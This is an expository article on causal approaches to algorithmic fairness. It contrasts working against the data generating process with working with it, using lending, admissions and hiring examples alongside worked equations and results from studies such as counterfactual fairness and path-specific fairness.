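# Working against or working with the data generating process in algorithmic fairness

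## The data generating process and two ways of treating it

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether predictions and decisions based on statistical models treat people unjustly, usually because of a protected attribute such as race or sex. Lenders, employers and universities train these models on records of past applicants. The data generating process is the set of real mechanisms, including social ones, that produce the values in such a dataset. For a credit file, these mechanisms include how the borrower handled money and which schools, employers, landlords and earlier lenders the borrower had to deal with. If some of these discriminated, a model that fits the records well is likely to pass the discrimination on.

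Researchers who study algorithmic fairness with causal models treat the data generating process in two ways. Some work against it by identifying the causal effects of race or sex that they consider unwanted and constraining the prediction to exclude those effects. Others work with it. They accept that a lender or a university controls little of the process, and they study how decisions and the population change each other over time. The terms come from *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (Tang, Zhang and Zhang, 2023), a survey in ACM Computing Surveys.

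### A lending case

A small model of lending can illustrate both ways of treating the data generating process. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) devised it in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, and Creager, Madras and colleagues (2020) redrew it as a causal graph in *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems*.

The protected attribute A is 1 for people in the disadvantaged group and 0 for everyone else. Each person has a credit score X between 300 and 850 and applies for a loan. The lender predicts whether the person would repay (Ŷ = 1) or default (Ŷ = 0), then decides whether to lend (D = 1) or refuse (D = 0). The outcome Y is whether the person would actually repay if they got the loan. Next year's score, X′, depends on whether the person gets the loan and, if so, whether they repay it. In the simulations that Creager and colleagues ran, borrowers gain 75 points if they repay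 and lose 150 if they default, while applicants who are refused keep their old score. This last assumption is optimistic, since a refusal can also cause money troubles.

A causal graph is a diagram of such a case, with arrows running from causes to their direct effects. One variable is a direct cause of another if changing the first from outside, with everything else held fixed, changes the distribution of the second. In the lending graph, arrows run from A to X, from A and X to both Y and Ŷ, from A, X and Ŷ to D, and from X, D and Y to next year's score. The arrows never form a loop, even though lending affects later credit scores, because next year's score is a separate variable from this year's.

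A structural causal model adds an equation for each variable, together with background factors U that stand for everything the graph does not explain:

- X = f_X(A, U_X)
- Y = f_Y(X, A, U_Y)
- Ŷ = h(X, A)
- D = f_D(Ŷ, X, A)
- X′ = X + 75 if D = 1 and Y = 1; X − 150 if D = 1 and Y = 0; X if D = 0

The equations are from Creager and colleagues, except that their version has no separate step for Ŷ and uses a coin toss to decide on applicants who fall exactly on the cut-off.

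Even here, the arrow from A to Y is open to dispute. Liu and colleagues assume in their paper that the score contains everything relevant to repayment, which would mean there is no such arrow. But their code lets the chance of repayment at a given score differ between the groups. Creager and colleagues noticed the mismatch and drew the graph to fit the code.

### Interventions and counterfactuals

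An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside and leaves the other equations unchanged. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, do(D = 1) means that every applicant gets a loan, whatever their score. On the graph, the intervention removes all arrows into D.

Giving everyone a loan differs from observing the people who got one. Suppose 90 per cent of last year's borrowers repaid. That figure is P(Y = 1 | D = 1), the repayment rate among people the lender chose for their high scores. If everyone got a loan, the repayment rate, P(Y = 1 | do(D = 1)), would be lower because it would include the low scorers. The lender cannot calculate this rate directly from its records, since it observes Y only for people who received loans.

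Lenders usually consider replacing one lending rule with another, and rarely consider lending to everyone. Creager and colleagues call this replacement a policy intervention, in which a new rule replaces the whole equation f_D. They simulated a lender that had used a cut-off of 620 for both groups, to estimate what other cut-offs would earn. A plain regression on the old records was least accurate for low cut-offs, where the old rule had left few loans to learn from.

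Counterfactuals concern a particular person. For example, the lender with the 620 cut-off refuses Ruth, an applicant with A = 1 and a score of 600. The counterfactual question is whether she would have got the loan had she belonged to the other group. Pearl's procedure for answering it has three steps. First, the analyst infers Ruth's background factors from her file. In the version by Creager and colleagues, U_X is a person's rank within their own group, so if 600 puts Ruth at the 40th percentile of her group (the percentiles here are made up), her U_X is 0.4. Second, the analyst sets A to 0. Third, the analyst recomputes everything downstream of A with U_X still at 0.4, which gives Ruth the score at the 40th percentile of the other group. If that score is 660, she gets the loan.

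The answer depends on the assumption that Ruth would have kept her rank, which no dataset can confirm because nobody is recorded as a member of both groups. A deeper worry is whether "had she belonged to the other group" describes anything definite. Creager and colleagues themselves warn that drawing an arrow from race to credit score is open to the criticism that race is a status society ascribes to people, not a cause of their social position.

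### Demographic parity and equal opportunity

Many fairness conditions do not require a causal graph. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) discusses the two that matter for what follows.

A prediction satisfies demographic parity if it is positive equally often in both groups:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

It satisfies equal opportunity if it is positive equally often among the people in each group who would in fact repay:

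P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1)

Liu and colleagues apply the same conditions to the decision D, so demographic parity means equal lending rates, and equal opportunity means equal lending rates among those who repay.

Suppose 100 people apply from each group, and 80 in the first and 40 in the second would repay. A lender that approves 60 from each group satisfies demographic parity, but at least 20 of its loans in the second group go to people who would default. It could satisfy equal opportunity by approving three quarters of the applicants who would repay in each group, which is 60 of the 80 in the first and 30 of the 40 in the second.

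Hardt and colleagues, following earlier work by Cynthia Dwork and others, raise two objections to demographic parity. First, it lets a lender choose applicants carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it accepts the same percentage of each. Second, when repayment rates differ between the groups, it rules out a perfect forecast, Ŷ = Y, even though they think such a forecast can hardly be called discriminatory. Equal opportunity always allows a perfect forecast.

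But equal opportunity uses Y as recorded. If people in one group default more often because employers underpay them, a forecast that tracks Y closely will also track the underpayment. Tang and colleagues argue in their survey that pushing the prediction towards the recorded outcome is not desirable when that outcome already contains discrimination. Equal opportunity is also hard to measure. The lender needs to know what share of good borrowers it approved, but it doesn't know which of the applicants it refused would have repaid, so checking this purely statistical condition requires causal inference.

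### Working against and working with

In Tang and colleagues' definition, working against the data generating process means identifying certain causal paths or effects as the discrimination and making sure they do not contaminate the prediction.

In the lending graph, A affects Ŷ by two routes. The direct route exists only if the lender uses A in its forecast, so the lender can close it by leaving A out. The other route, through the credit score, is harder to close because the score is also the lender's main source of information. The lender would have to base its forecast on the part of the score that A does not affect, which in this model is U_X, the applicant's rank within their group. Ruth, at the 40th percentile of her group, would then get the same forecast as a person at the 40th percentile of the other group, whose score is 660. Her forecast would be the same if she had belonged to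 that group, a condition called counterfactual fairness.

The lender cannot tell from the graph whether it should close the second route, because that is a moral question. The arrow from A to X means that group membership affects scores. Someone who considers that effect legitimate would close only the direct route.

The lender has changed only one equation, h. The arrow from A to X is unchanged, Ruth's score is still 600, and she is still as likely to repay as other people in her group with that score. If that probability is one half, the loan she now receives will lower her score by 37.5 points on average, because repaying would raise it by 75 and defaulting would lower it by 150.

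According to Tang and colleagues, working with the process means recognising that the lender has limited control over it and focusing on how decisions and data affect each other, in the hope of bringing about a fairer population later. The lender can choose only h and f_D in the graph. The equations for X and Y summarise what schools, employers and housing markets do, and a credit bureau computes the score by its own policy.

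The analyst follows the arrows out of D. Under the 620 cut-off, the lender refuses Ruth, which leaves her score at 600, so in this model it refuses her every year after that too. Under a 590 cut-off, she gets a loan, and a year later her score is 675 if she repays, which is above the old cut-off, or 450 if she defaults. Her expected change in score therefore depends on her chance of repaying. The analyst averages these changes over everyone in a group and compares the averages under several lending rules. To project further ahead, the analyst replaces X with X′ and runs the equations again.

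The two approaches require different causal knowledge. A lender that works against the process has to know how A affects everything the forecast uses. Liu and colleagues say that their own model "avoids the delicate modeling step involving the sensitive attribute". It requires only the mechanism by which a decision affects a later score. That seems an advantage, since a credit bureau can measure repayment and default, whereas nobody can run an experiment on a person's race. But Liu and colleagues take the numbers in that mechanism as known. Creager and colleagues call this a very strong assumption, since in practice somebody has to estimate them from data with most of the low-score loans missing.

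Tang and colleagues have three reservations about working against the process:

1. The modelling is delicate, because the analyst must decide whether the graph describes the real outcome or the prediction, and the world as it is or an ideal one, and an analysis that confuses these is hard to justify.
2. The process may lie outside the decision-maker's control, so that deleting an arrow from a graph, or intervening once and for all, does not amount to changing society.
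3. Predictions that meet a causal fairness condition today may have unwelcome effects later, as a simulation of college admissions by Nilforoshan and colleagues suggested.

These objections differ in strength. Delicate modelling is a serious obstacle in practice. *Decomposing Discrimination* (2026) cites a review of 414 articles on credit scoring that found no study applying counterfactual fairness to real credit data, which the reviewers attributed to the difficulty of specifying the graph. But working with the process also requires a graph, as well as a correct account of the dynamics. The disputed arrow from A to Y would be a problem for both approaches. The objection about control is the one that separates them, and it applies only if the aim is to change society. A lender that only wants its own forecasts to be free of certain effects does control those forecasts, as Tang and colleagues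 acknowledge. Unwelcome effects have to be assessed case by case, through calculation and evidence.

A lender does not have to choose between the two approaches. *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (2025) treats short-term and long-term fairness as two requirements on the same sequence of decisions. It reports earlier work in which banning any direct effect of the protected attribute on decisions could interfere with long-term fairness. Its own analysis finds that a different short-term condition, "benefit fairness", need not conflict with long-term fairness.

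### Two distinctions that cut across this one

This contrast differs from the older one between causal and statistical criteria, though the two are easy to confuse. Hardt and colleagues call a criterion oblivious if it depends only on the joint distribution of A, Y and Ŷ, as demographic parity and equal opportunity do. They proved that two situations with different causal structures, which people might judge differently, can produce the same joint distribution, so no oblivious test can distinguish them. *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) makes a similar complaint on moral grounds, arguing that the same gap in an algorithm's performance should trouble us more in a society where the disadvantaged group suffers deeper injustice. Causal criteria are meant to account for what the statistics leave out.

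Tang and colleagues place both approaches, working against the process and working with it, within causal analysis, and the examples support this. *Tier Balancing* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which they cite for the second approach, has a purely statistical goal: after some number of lending rounds, a person's hidden socio-economic standing should be independent of their group. It needs a causal graph covering several time steps to find out which decisions lead to that goal. Liu and colleagues likewise take two statistical criteria and examine how each affects next year's scores.

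The lending graph shows that the two distinctions cut across each other. A forecast that depends only on U_X, an applicant's rank within their group, satisfies demographic parity because ranks are distributed independently of A. If the lender approves everyone above a certain rank, it approves the same top share of each group. A lender that set a separate cut-off for each group to equalise its lending rates, without using a causal graph, would approve exactly the same people. Counterfactual fairness achieved through ranks therefore has the same effect on later scores in this model as demographic parity, whether good or bad.

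"Static" and "statistical" also mean different things. In *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning*, Gohar, Tang and colleagues (2024) use "static" for approaches that assess fairness at a single point in time and assume that the surroundings stay constant, whether the criterion is statistical or causal. Demographic parity, a statistical criterion, and counterfactual fairness, a causal one, are both static in this sense.

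The other distinction is between individual and group fairness. Counterfactual fairness is a condition on each person's prediction. A lender can also work against the process at the group level by requiring that the direct effect of A on Ŷ be zero across the whole population, without claiming anything about what would have happened to Ruth in particular. Those who work with the process mostly report group averages, such as the mean change in score, but a rule that raises the average in Ruth's group may still leave her own score at 450. They could also follow one person over the years, and Creager and colleagues point out that the same causal model yields short-term and long-term outcomes for individuals as well as for groups.

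## Removing unwanted causal effects from predictions

A lender that works against the data generating process must first specify which effects of race or sex to exclude from its forecast. The main criteria for doing so were introduced in 2017 and 2018, and they differ in which causal paths they forbid.

### Direct and indirect effects

In 1996 a US appeals court wrote that the central question in an employment discrimination case is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race, age or sex and "everything else had been the same". *Fair Inference on Outcomes* (Nabi and Shpitser, 2017) turns this question into a quantity that an analyst can estimate.

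Take hiring, where A is 1 for women and 0 for men, M stands for the applicant's qualifications, and Y is whether the applicant gets the job. M is a mediator, a variable on a path from A to Y. The notation Y(a, M(a′)) means the result if the employer saw sex a while the applicant had the qualifications they would have had with sex a′. The total effect of A then splits into two parts:

- natural direct effect = E[Y(1, M(0))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]
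- natural indirect effect = E[Y(1, M(1))] − E[Y(1, M(0))]

Suppose the employer would hire 30 per cent of applicants if all were men, 24 per cent if they had men's qualifications but the employer believed they were women, and 20 per cent if all were women. The direct effect is −6 percentage points and the indirect effect is −4. The court is asking about the direct effect.

An analyst who has only records compares women and men with the same qualifications m and the same background characteristics c, then averages the differences over the qualifications that men have:

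Σ (E[Y | A = 1, m, c] − E[Y | A = 0, m, c]) · P(m | A = 0, c) · P(c)

This gives the direct effect only if no unrecorded factor affects both the qualifications and the hiring.

Sometimes part of the indirect effect is objectionable too. Nabi and Shpitser imagine a construction firm where sex affects how many children an applicant has and how the applicant does on a strength test. They consider it wrong for the number of children to influence hiring, but reasonable to require strength. The analyst then needs a path-specific effect, which is the change in Y when A switches from 0 to 1 along the unfair paths and stays at 0 along all others.

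To remove such an effect, Nabi and Shpitser choose the statistical model that best fits the records while keeping the unfair effect between two chosen bounds. They say this model describes a "fair world". New applicants come from the real world, so their records already contain the unfair effect. Nabi and Shpitser therefore ignore an applicant's recorded values for the variables in question and average over the possible values instead.

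They tried the method on two datasets. The first covers defendants in Broward County, Florida, whom the authorities had scored with the risk tool COMPAS. They aimed to predict reoffending without any direct effect of race. In the unconstrained model, race directly multiplied the odds of reoffending by 1.3, and the constraint kept that figure between 0.95 and 1.05. Accuracy fell from 67.8 to 66.4 per cent, whereas leaving race out of the model lowered it to 64.0 per cent. The second dataset, Adult, records whether people earn more than $50,000 a year. They removed the direct effect of sex and all of its effect through marital status, and accuracy fell from 82 to 72 per cent. Leaving out only sex would have kept accuracy at 82 per cent, but sex would still have affected the predictions through marital status.

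### Resolving variables and proxies

An analyst can judge single variables instead of whole paths. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla et al., 2017) offers two ways to do this, which start from opposite presumptions.

The sceptic distrusts every path from A to the prediction Ŷ unless it passes through a resolving variable, meaning one that A influences in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. A prediction exhibits unresolved discrimination if the graph contains a directed path from A to Ŷ with no resolving variable on it. In graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, for example, women had a lower admission rate overall because they applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. If department choice is a resolving variable, the path from sex through department choice to admission is acceptable.

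The benevolent viewpoint accepts every path unless it runs through a proxy, such as a person's name or the language they speak at home. If Q is the proxy, a prediction is free of proxy discrimination when, for all values q and q′,

P(Ŷ | do(Q = q)) = P(Ŷ | do(Q = q′))

In other words, intervening to change the names on applications would not change the distribution of forecasts. Researchers have run this experiment by sending employers identical résumés under different names.

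Suppose a feature X depends on A and on the proxy, so that X = αA + βQ + N, where N is everything else that affects X. The forecast is Ŷ = λ₁Q + λ₂X. If the analyst sets Q to q, the forecast becomes

Ŷ = (λ₁ + λ₂β)q + λ₂(αA + N)

The proxy's influence cancels out when λ₁ = −λ₂β, which leaves Ŷ = λ₂(X − βQ). The lender therefore has to use the proxy to subtract its influence. Leaving the proxy out is enough only if it affects none of the other inputs.

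The same method removes unresolved discrimination, but it requires the lender to use A itself. A lender that is not allowed to use A has no general way to cancel its effect on X. In the linear example, the lender has to drop X altogether and loses the legitimate information in it.

### Counterfactual fairness and the 60/70 example

The criteria so far concern populations. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, put the condition on each person. A predictor is counterfactually fair if, for every file X = x, A = a, every prediction y and every other group a′,

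P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

Both sides describe the same person, with the same file and background factors U, but the left side puts the person in their actual group and the right side puts them in the other one. The forecast must have the same distribution in both cases. A forecast meets this condition if it uses only variables that A does not affect. Few recorded variables qualify, so Kusner and colleagues infer the background factors and use those.

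Suppose a university admits students by a test score, and the test costs members of the disadvantaged group 10 points for reasons that have nothing to do with their preparation, U:

X = U − 10A

An applicant with A = 1 has a score of 60. The university follows Pearl's three steps, as in Ruth's case. It infers U = 60 + 10 = 70 from the file (abduction), sets A to 0 (action), and recomputes the score as 70 (prediction).

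The fair predictor, which uses U, forecasts 70 for this applicant in either group, while the ordinary predictor, which uses X, forecasts 60 in one group and 70 in the other. If the university admits everyone above 65, the applicant, whose recorded score is 60, gets in only under the fair predictor. That predictor doesn't change the recorded score, so another university that uses the score will still reject them.

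Since U = X + 10A, the university needs to know the applicant's group to correct the score. Kusner and colleagues proved more generally that when A and U both affect X in a linear model but only U affects Y, regressing Y on X alone is unfair, while regressing Y on both X and A is fair. In their example, members of one race buy more red cars but drive no worse, so an insurer that looks only at car colour overcharges them.

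That shortcut fails if A also affects Y, because the regression then learns this effect and reproduces it in its predictions. Their algorithm avoids this by first inferring U for every person in the training data, then fitting a model that predicts Y using only U and any features that A does not affect. If the data don't determine U exactly, the algorithm draws many plausible values of U and averages the resulting predictions.

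The forecast X + 10A also shows that these criteria can contradict each other. A has a direct effect of +10 on the forecast and an indirect effect of −10 through the score. The two cancel, so the forecast satisfies counterfactual fairness. A ban on direct effects would forbid this forecast and allow the plain score. The court's test, taken literally, would do the same, since two applicants with a score of 60 can get different forecasts because of their group. An institution that adopts counterfactual fairness has to argue that equal treatment can require different forecasts for applicants with the same score.

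### The law school study

Kusner and colleagues tested their approach on a Law School Admission Council survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools. They aimed to predict each student's first-year average grade from race, sex, entrance exam score (LSAT) and earlier grade-point average (GPA). They believed that race and sex had biased the LSAT scores, the GPAs and the first-year grades, so no recorded variable was safe to use unadjusted.

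They built two fair predictors. The first, Fair K, assumes that a hidden variable K, the student's knowledge, affects GPA, LSAT and first-year grades, and that K is independent of race and sex. The equation for GPA, for instance, is a normal distribution with mean

b + w₁K + w₂·race + w₃·sex

The analysts estimated each student's K from the data and predicted the grade from K alone.

The second predictor, Fair Add, makes the stronger assumption that each measure is a sum of contributions from race and sex plus an error term independent of both. The analysts predicted GPA and LSAT from race and sex, then used the residuals, the differences between the actual and predicted scores, to predict first-year grades. This is the same correction as in the 60/70 example, except that the adjustment, 10 points there, is estimated from data.

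They trained on 80 per cent of the students and measured the root-mean-square error on the rest:

| Predictor | Inputs | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Full | GPA, LSAT, race, sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | GPA, LSAT | 0.894 |
| Fair Add | residuals of GPA and LSAT | 0.918 |
| Fair K | inferred knowledge | 0.929 |

The two fair predictors had errors about 5 and 6 per cent higher than the full model's. But these errors measure the distance from recorded grades, which Kusner and colleagues themselves consider biased, so reproducing the bias lowers a predictor's measured error.

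They also checked whether the two ordinary predictors were unfair. They fitted the model with K to the survey, simulated students from it with their actual and with altered race or sex, and compared the predicted grades. Changing race shifted both models' predictions, the full model's more than the unaware model's. Changing sex made hardly any difference to either, because the fitted effect of sex on GPA and LSAT was weak. Since the simulated students came from the researchers' own model, the exercise tests the method while taking its assumptions for granted. Kusner and colleagues defend this as normal practice in causal inference. They add that data cannot in general refute such equations, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same observations.

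### Correcting some paths and leaving others

Counterfactual fairness removes the whole effect of the protected attribute A, which is too much if part of that effect is legitimate. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (Chiappa and Gillam, 2018) instead requires a decision to match the one the person would have received if their protected attribute had been different along the unfair paths only.

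Suppose the university adds points for work experience to the test score. Membership of the disadvantaged group lowers the experience points by 5 on average, which the university considers fair. The applicant with a test score of 60 has 20 points for experience and so a total of 80. Full counterfactual fairness would correct both scores and give 70 + 25 = 95. The path-specific version corrects only the test score and gives 70 + 20 = 90.

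*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan et al., 2022) describes a procedure for larger graphs in which the analyst goes through the equations twice. In the first pass, the analyst computes every variable with A at its original value. In the second, the analyst sets A to the other value and recomputes each variable, using the new value of any input that arrives along one of the chosen paths and the first-pass value of every other input.

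*PC-Fairness* (2019) gives a general formula for the effect that has to vanish. If π is the set of unfair paths and O = o is what the analyst knows about the person, the effect is

P(Ŷ = y with A = a′ along π and A = a elsewhere | o) − P(Ŷ = y with A = a | o)

Tang and colleagues point out that this becomes counterfactual fairness when π contains every path and o is the person's whole file. When o is empty, it is an average over the population. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) derives several older criteria in the same way in a table.

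Unlike Nabi and Shpitser, Chiappa and Gillam keep an applicant's own data and correct it. In a linear model, the unfair effect is a sum of products of coefficients, which they subtract from the prediction. For more complicated data, they train a neural network to infer the hidden factors, much as the university inferred the 70.

They tested this on the records of 4,526 Berkeley applicants. Berkeley admitted 45.5 per cent of the men and 30.4 per cent of the women. They altered the data so that sex also affected admission directly. A model that used this illegitimate path predicted the altered decisions with 71.6 per cent accuracy, and one that used only the department reached 67.9 per cent. Their corrected model reached 67.1 per cent, so most of the accuracy it lost came from removing the illegitimate effect.

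When Chiappa and Gillam corrected for the same unfair paths as Nabi and Shpitser on the Adult data, accuracy fell from about 83 per cent to between 79 and 82 per cent, depending on how long they trained the model. Still longer training lowered it to 74 per cent, which they describe as the level of a dummy classifier. By that measure, Nabi and Shpitser's constrained model, at 72 per cent, was no longer useful. Much of the apparent loss of accuracy from fairness on these data therefore came from discarding information about individuals. On a small German credit dataset, Chiappa and Gillam removed the direct effect of sex and its effect through savings and housing, and final accuracy was 76 per cent with and without the correction.

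The correction depends on how accurate the model's equations are. If the real effect of A includes a term missing from the model, the inferred background factors absorb it, and a prediction meant to ignore A will still depend on A. Chiappa and Gillam add a penalty during training that makes the distributions of the inferred factors more similar across the two groups. Kusner and colleagues consider such a penalty neither necessary nor sufficient, since a justified causal model would not need it.

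### Who decides which paths are unfair

All of these methods require a list of unfair paths or variables that does not come from the data. Kilbertus and colleagues write that a proxy is at first only a descendant of A "that we choose to label as a proxy". *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (2019) leaves the choice to context and background ethics, and *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024) leaves it to ethical standards and the particular domain. In practice, the person who builds the model draws up the list unless someone with authority over them has already done so.

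Researchers give different grounds for deciding which causal effects are unwanted. Nabi and Shpitser appeal to relevance, since a fitness test is appropriate for construction work but not for accounting. In the case of children, they appeal to a consensus that having children should not harm women's careers. Kusner and colleagues accept the Berkeley figures because they regard the choice of department as the applicant's own and hold that free will overrides any cultural conditions behind it. Someone who thinks schools steer girls away from the less competitive departments could reject that judgement without disputing the figures, and would then want to correct for department choice too.

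The law settles some of these questions. Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 restricts employment practices that produce large disparities, but it makes an exception for business necessity. *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2025) explains that an employer may be allowed to use a variable that correlates with race or sex if the business cannot do as well without it. Some rulings of the European Court of Justice have also considered how much a fairness constraint would reduce accuracy.

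The law on proxies is less settled. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) discusses Prince and Schwarcz's legal account, in which a feature is a proxy only if it predicts the outcome because of its association with the protected characteristic. A university major that predicts job performance because it teaches the relevant skills would not count, even if few women choose it. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) surveys many such accounts and concludes that there is no single clear definition.

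### The case for constraining predictions

A university can decide how its forecasts use applicants' files, but it cannot change the schooling those applicants received. Kusner and colleagues claim only this kind of control for their method. A reviewer asked them what happens if banks lend fairly but customers still avoid businesses owned by women. They replied that their method covers "only what we can influence" by changing how institutions make algorithm-aided decisions, and that it cannot directly change society's biases. They believe that isolated acts of fairness help in the long run, but they leave this for others to model. Whether it holds for these particular criteria is a separate empirical question. Even so, the injustice an applicant will face from other people does not excuse a bank for treating her unjustly.

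The approach also addresses a rejected applicant's complaint that "I would have got in if I had been white". A group average cannot settle this because, as Kusner and colleagues point out, a predictor could have an average effect of zero while discriminating strongly against half the population and in favour of the other half. Counterfactual fairness rules this out by requiring the condition to hold for every individual. The applicant with a score of 60 can be told that the forecast is 70 and would have been 70 in the other group. That answer depends on the 10-point adjustment and on the contested idea of changing someone's race in a model, but the adjustment is explicit, so the applicant or a court can dispute it. Kilbertus and colleagues consider it a merit of causal criteria that they encourage people to work out their assumptions and discuss them openly.

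The fair forecast can be more or less accurate than the biased one. In the 60/70 example, if first-year performance depends on preparation alone, the biased test understates what the applicant will achieve, and the fair forecast of 70 is more accurate. But if whatever took 10 points off the test also takes 10 points off the first-year results, the fair forecast is 10 points too high.

Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, work out when the first kind of case holds. They compare a biased training population with an unbiased target population, and prove that the most accurate counterfactually fair predictor in the first is the most accurate predictor of any kind in the second, under either of two conditions:

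- The link between A and Y arises because both affected who got into the dataset, and the outcome is equally common in the two populations. For instance, a hospital has lab results mainly for people who are ill or well off.
- The link arises because A and the predictors affected who got into the dataset. For instance, a bank has records only of people who chose it, and that choice depended on their finances and their group.

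Both cases require the association between A and Y to be "purely spurious". This means that, once A is known, all the information in the file about Y must be in the part that A does not affect. A fair predictor uses exactly that part, so fairness does not reduce its accuracy once the selection is gone.

The experiment testing the theorem used the Adult data with an artificial protected attribute and three kinds of bias added. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions in the unbiased population.

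| Bias in the training data | Model using A | Model without A | Counterfactually fair model | Model trained on unbiased data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mismeasured outcome | 80.31 | 81.14 | 82.04 | 86.74 |
| Selection by outcome | 85.66 | 86.52 | 86.63 | 86.55 |
| Selection by predictors | 87.00 | 86.98 | 86.99 | 86.80 |

When the data were selected by outcome, the fair model scored lower than the model using A on the biased data (86.10 against 87.71 per cent) and higher on the unbiased data, as the theorem predicts. When the data were selected by predictors, the two models scored about the same. The fair model gained most when the outcome was mismeasured, for example because police record crimes by one group more often. However, the theorem does not cover that case, and the model still scored nearly 5 points below what clean data would allow.

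Anthis and Veitch also show that in these three settings counterfactual fairness is equivalent to a statistical criterion that an analyst can check without counterfactuals. When the outcome is mismeasured, for instance, counterfactual fairness is equivalent to demographic parity. This makes the condition easier to enforce, provided the analyst knows which kind of bias is present.

The theorem does not cover the most troubling case, in which discrimination has actually made people less able to repay a loan. A then affects Y, so the association between them is not spurious. Two papers from 2025 address this case and seem to conflict.

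In *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025) propose predicting as if in a "fictitious and normatively desired" world, where protected attributes have no direct or indirect effect on the outcome. Since nobody has data from that world, they alter the real records. One of their two methods gives each member of the disadvantaged group the value at the same rank in the other group, as in Ruth's case. They alter both the features and the outcomes, then train an ordinary model.

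The study first used 25 simulations, which made it possible to construct the fictitious world and test against it. Tightening a demographic parity constraint on a model trained on real data lowered its performance on real test data and raised it on fictitious test data. The study then used 83,808 mortgage applications from Wisconsin in 2022, in which lenders had approved 67.9 per cent of the White applicants and 48.6 per cent of the Black ones. A model trained and tested on the original records predicted approval at rates 19 percentage points apart for the two groups. On altered records the gap was about one point, and the model ranked cases about as well as before (0.712 or 0.713, against 0.716, on a scale where 1 is perfect). Because the outcome in these data is whether the lender approved the loan, the results don't show whether the extra borrowers would have repaid.

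Plečko and Bareinboim score predictions against outcomes as recorded, and find that fairness and accuracy are almost always in conflict. They split the loss of accuracy by causal path. In their simplest example A is a coin toss, a mediator is M = βA + ε, and the outcome is Y = αA + γM plus noise. Removing the direct effect raises the mean squared error by α²/2. Removing the indirect effect as well adds

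β²γ²/2 + αβγ + γ²σ²

where σ² is the variance of ε. An institution can then compare paths by how much each reduces the gap between the groups per unit of lost accuracy, and start with the cheapest.

The last term, γ²σ², is the predictive value of differences in M that are unrelated to A. The predictor loses this information because Plečko and Bareinboim require the direct and indirect effects to be zero separately, which in this linear case means ignoring M. The forecast γ(M − βA), built like X + 10A, would keep it because its direct and indirect effects cancel. Part of the lost accuracy they measure therefore comes from their definition of fairness, and a lender content with counterfactual fairness could avoid that part.

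The rest of the disagreement comes from the choice of test data. Leininger and colleagues ask how well a model predicts in a fictitious world without discrimination, whereas Plečko and Bareinboim ask how well it predicts in the real one. A bank might encounter the unbiased population in Anthis and Veitch's theorem, for example by opening branches where it had none, but it can't encounter the fictitious world. If it lends based on forecasts for that world, it will still collect repayments in the real one. Kusner and colleagues concede that it may sound unfair to make banks bear the cost of this difference, even if the borrowers are not to blame for it either.

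## What a causal graph of discrimination has to represent

Removing an effect of race or sex from a forecast makes sense only if the causal graph describes the variable the analyst wants to make fair, the analyst knows whether the graph depicts the present world or an ideal one, and the protected attribute could change while the other mechanisms stayed the same. Careful modelling can satisfy the first two conditions, but researchers disagree about whether race and sex can ever satisfy the third.

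### The outcome and the forecast have different graphs

In their survey, Tang and colleagues use basketball players as an example. Sex affects height, height determines a player's position on court, and position determines how many points the player scores in a season. The graph for the outcome is a chain:

sex → height → position → points

Now a team trains a regression to forecast the points from sex, height and position. The regression uses all three as inputs, whatever their causal order, so each has an arrow to the forecast Ŷ. The direct arrows from sex and height to Ŷ have no counterpart in the graph for Y.

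Some made-up figures show why this matters. Men and women play in one league, where players near the basket score 500 points a season and the others 400. If 40 per cent of the men and 10 per cent of the women play near the basket, men average 440 points and women 410, and the whole gap of 30 comes from position. With perfect records and enough data, the regression would learn to ignore sex. But if the records list some players in the wrong position, a player's sex helps the regression guess where they really play. Even if these errors leave each group's totals unchanged, the regression might settle on

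Ŷ = 402 + 80 × (listed near the basket) + 6 × (male)

with no weight on height, to keep the example simple. The averages are still 440 and 410. An auditor who takes the chain and writes Ŷ in place of Y will conclude that all 30 points run through height and position, and may find that acceptable. In fact 6 of them come straight from sex, since a man and a woman of the same height and listed position get different forecasts.

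The opposite mismatch occurs in the lending case if group membership affects repayment directly but the lender leaves it out of the forecast. An auditor who uses the graph for Y would then wrongly accuse the lender of using group membership.

A forecast shares the outcome's graph if the team fits an equation for each arrow of the chain and computes the forecast by working through them. Even then, the auditor's equations may differ from the team's. Tang et al. think that auditors often put the forecast into the outcome's graph without asking how it was computed, citing Kilbertus et al. and Kusner et al. as examples.

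They propose rewriting the causal criteria with Y in place of Ŷ and using them only to detect discrimination in data. Counterfactual fairness, for instance, becomes a condition on what a person would really have scored or repaid. For forecasts, they recommend statistical criteria such as demographic parity, assuming the data have already passed the causal test.

This gives up more than it needs to. The equation for Ŷ is the only one in the graph that nobody has to guess, because the auditor can inspect or query the model. An auditor who combines it with a causal account of the inputs has a correct graph of the forecast. Tang and colleagues correctly object that such a graph no longer describes how points or repayments come about in the real world, but the auditor can still use it to answer a rejected applicant who asks whether the forecast would have been different for a man.

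### Present worlds and ideal worlds

A causal graph can have three sources, which Tang and colleagues treat as three ways of reading it:

- An algorithm recovered the graph from the data, under certain assumptions.
- The analyst believes, from background knowledge, that the data arose in this way.
- The analyst thinks the graph would hold in an ideal world without discrimination.

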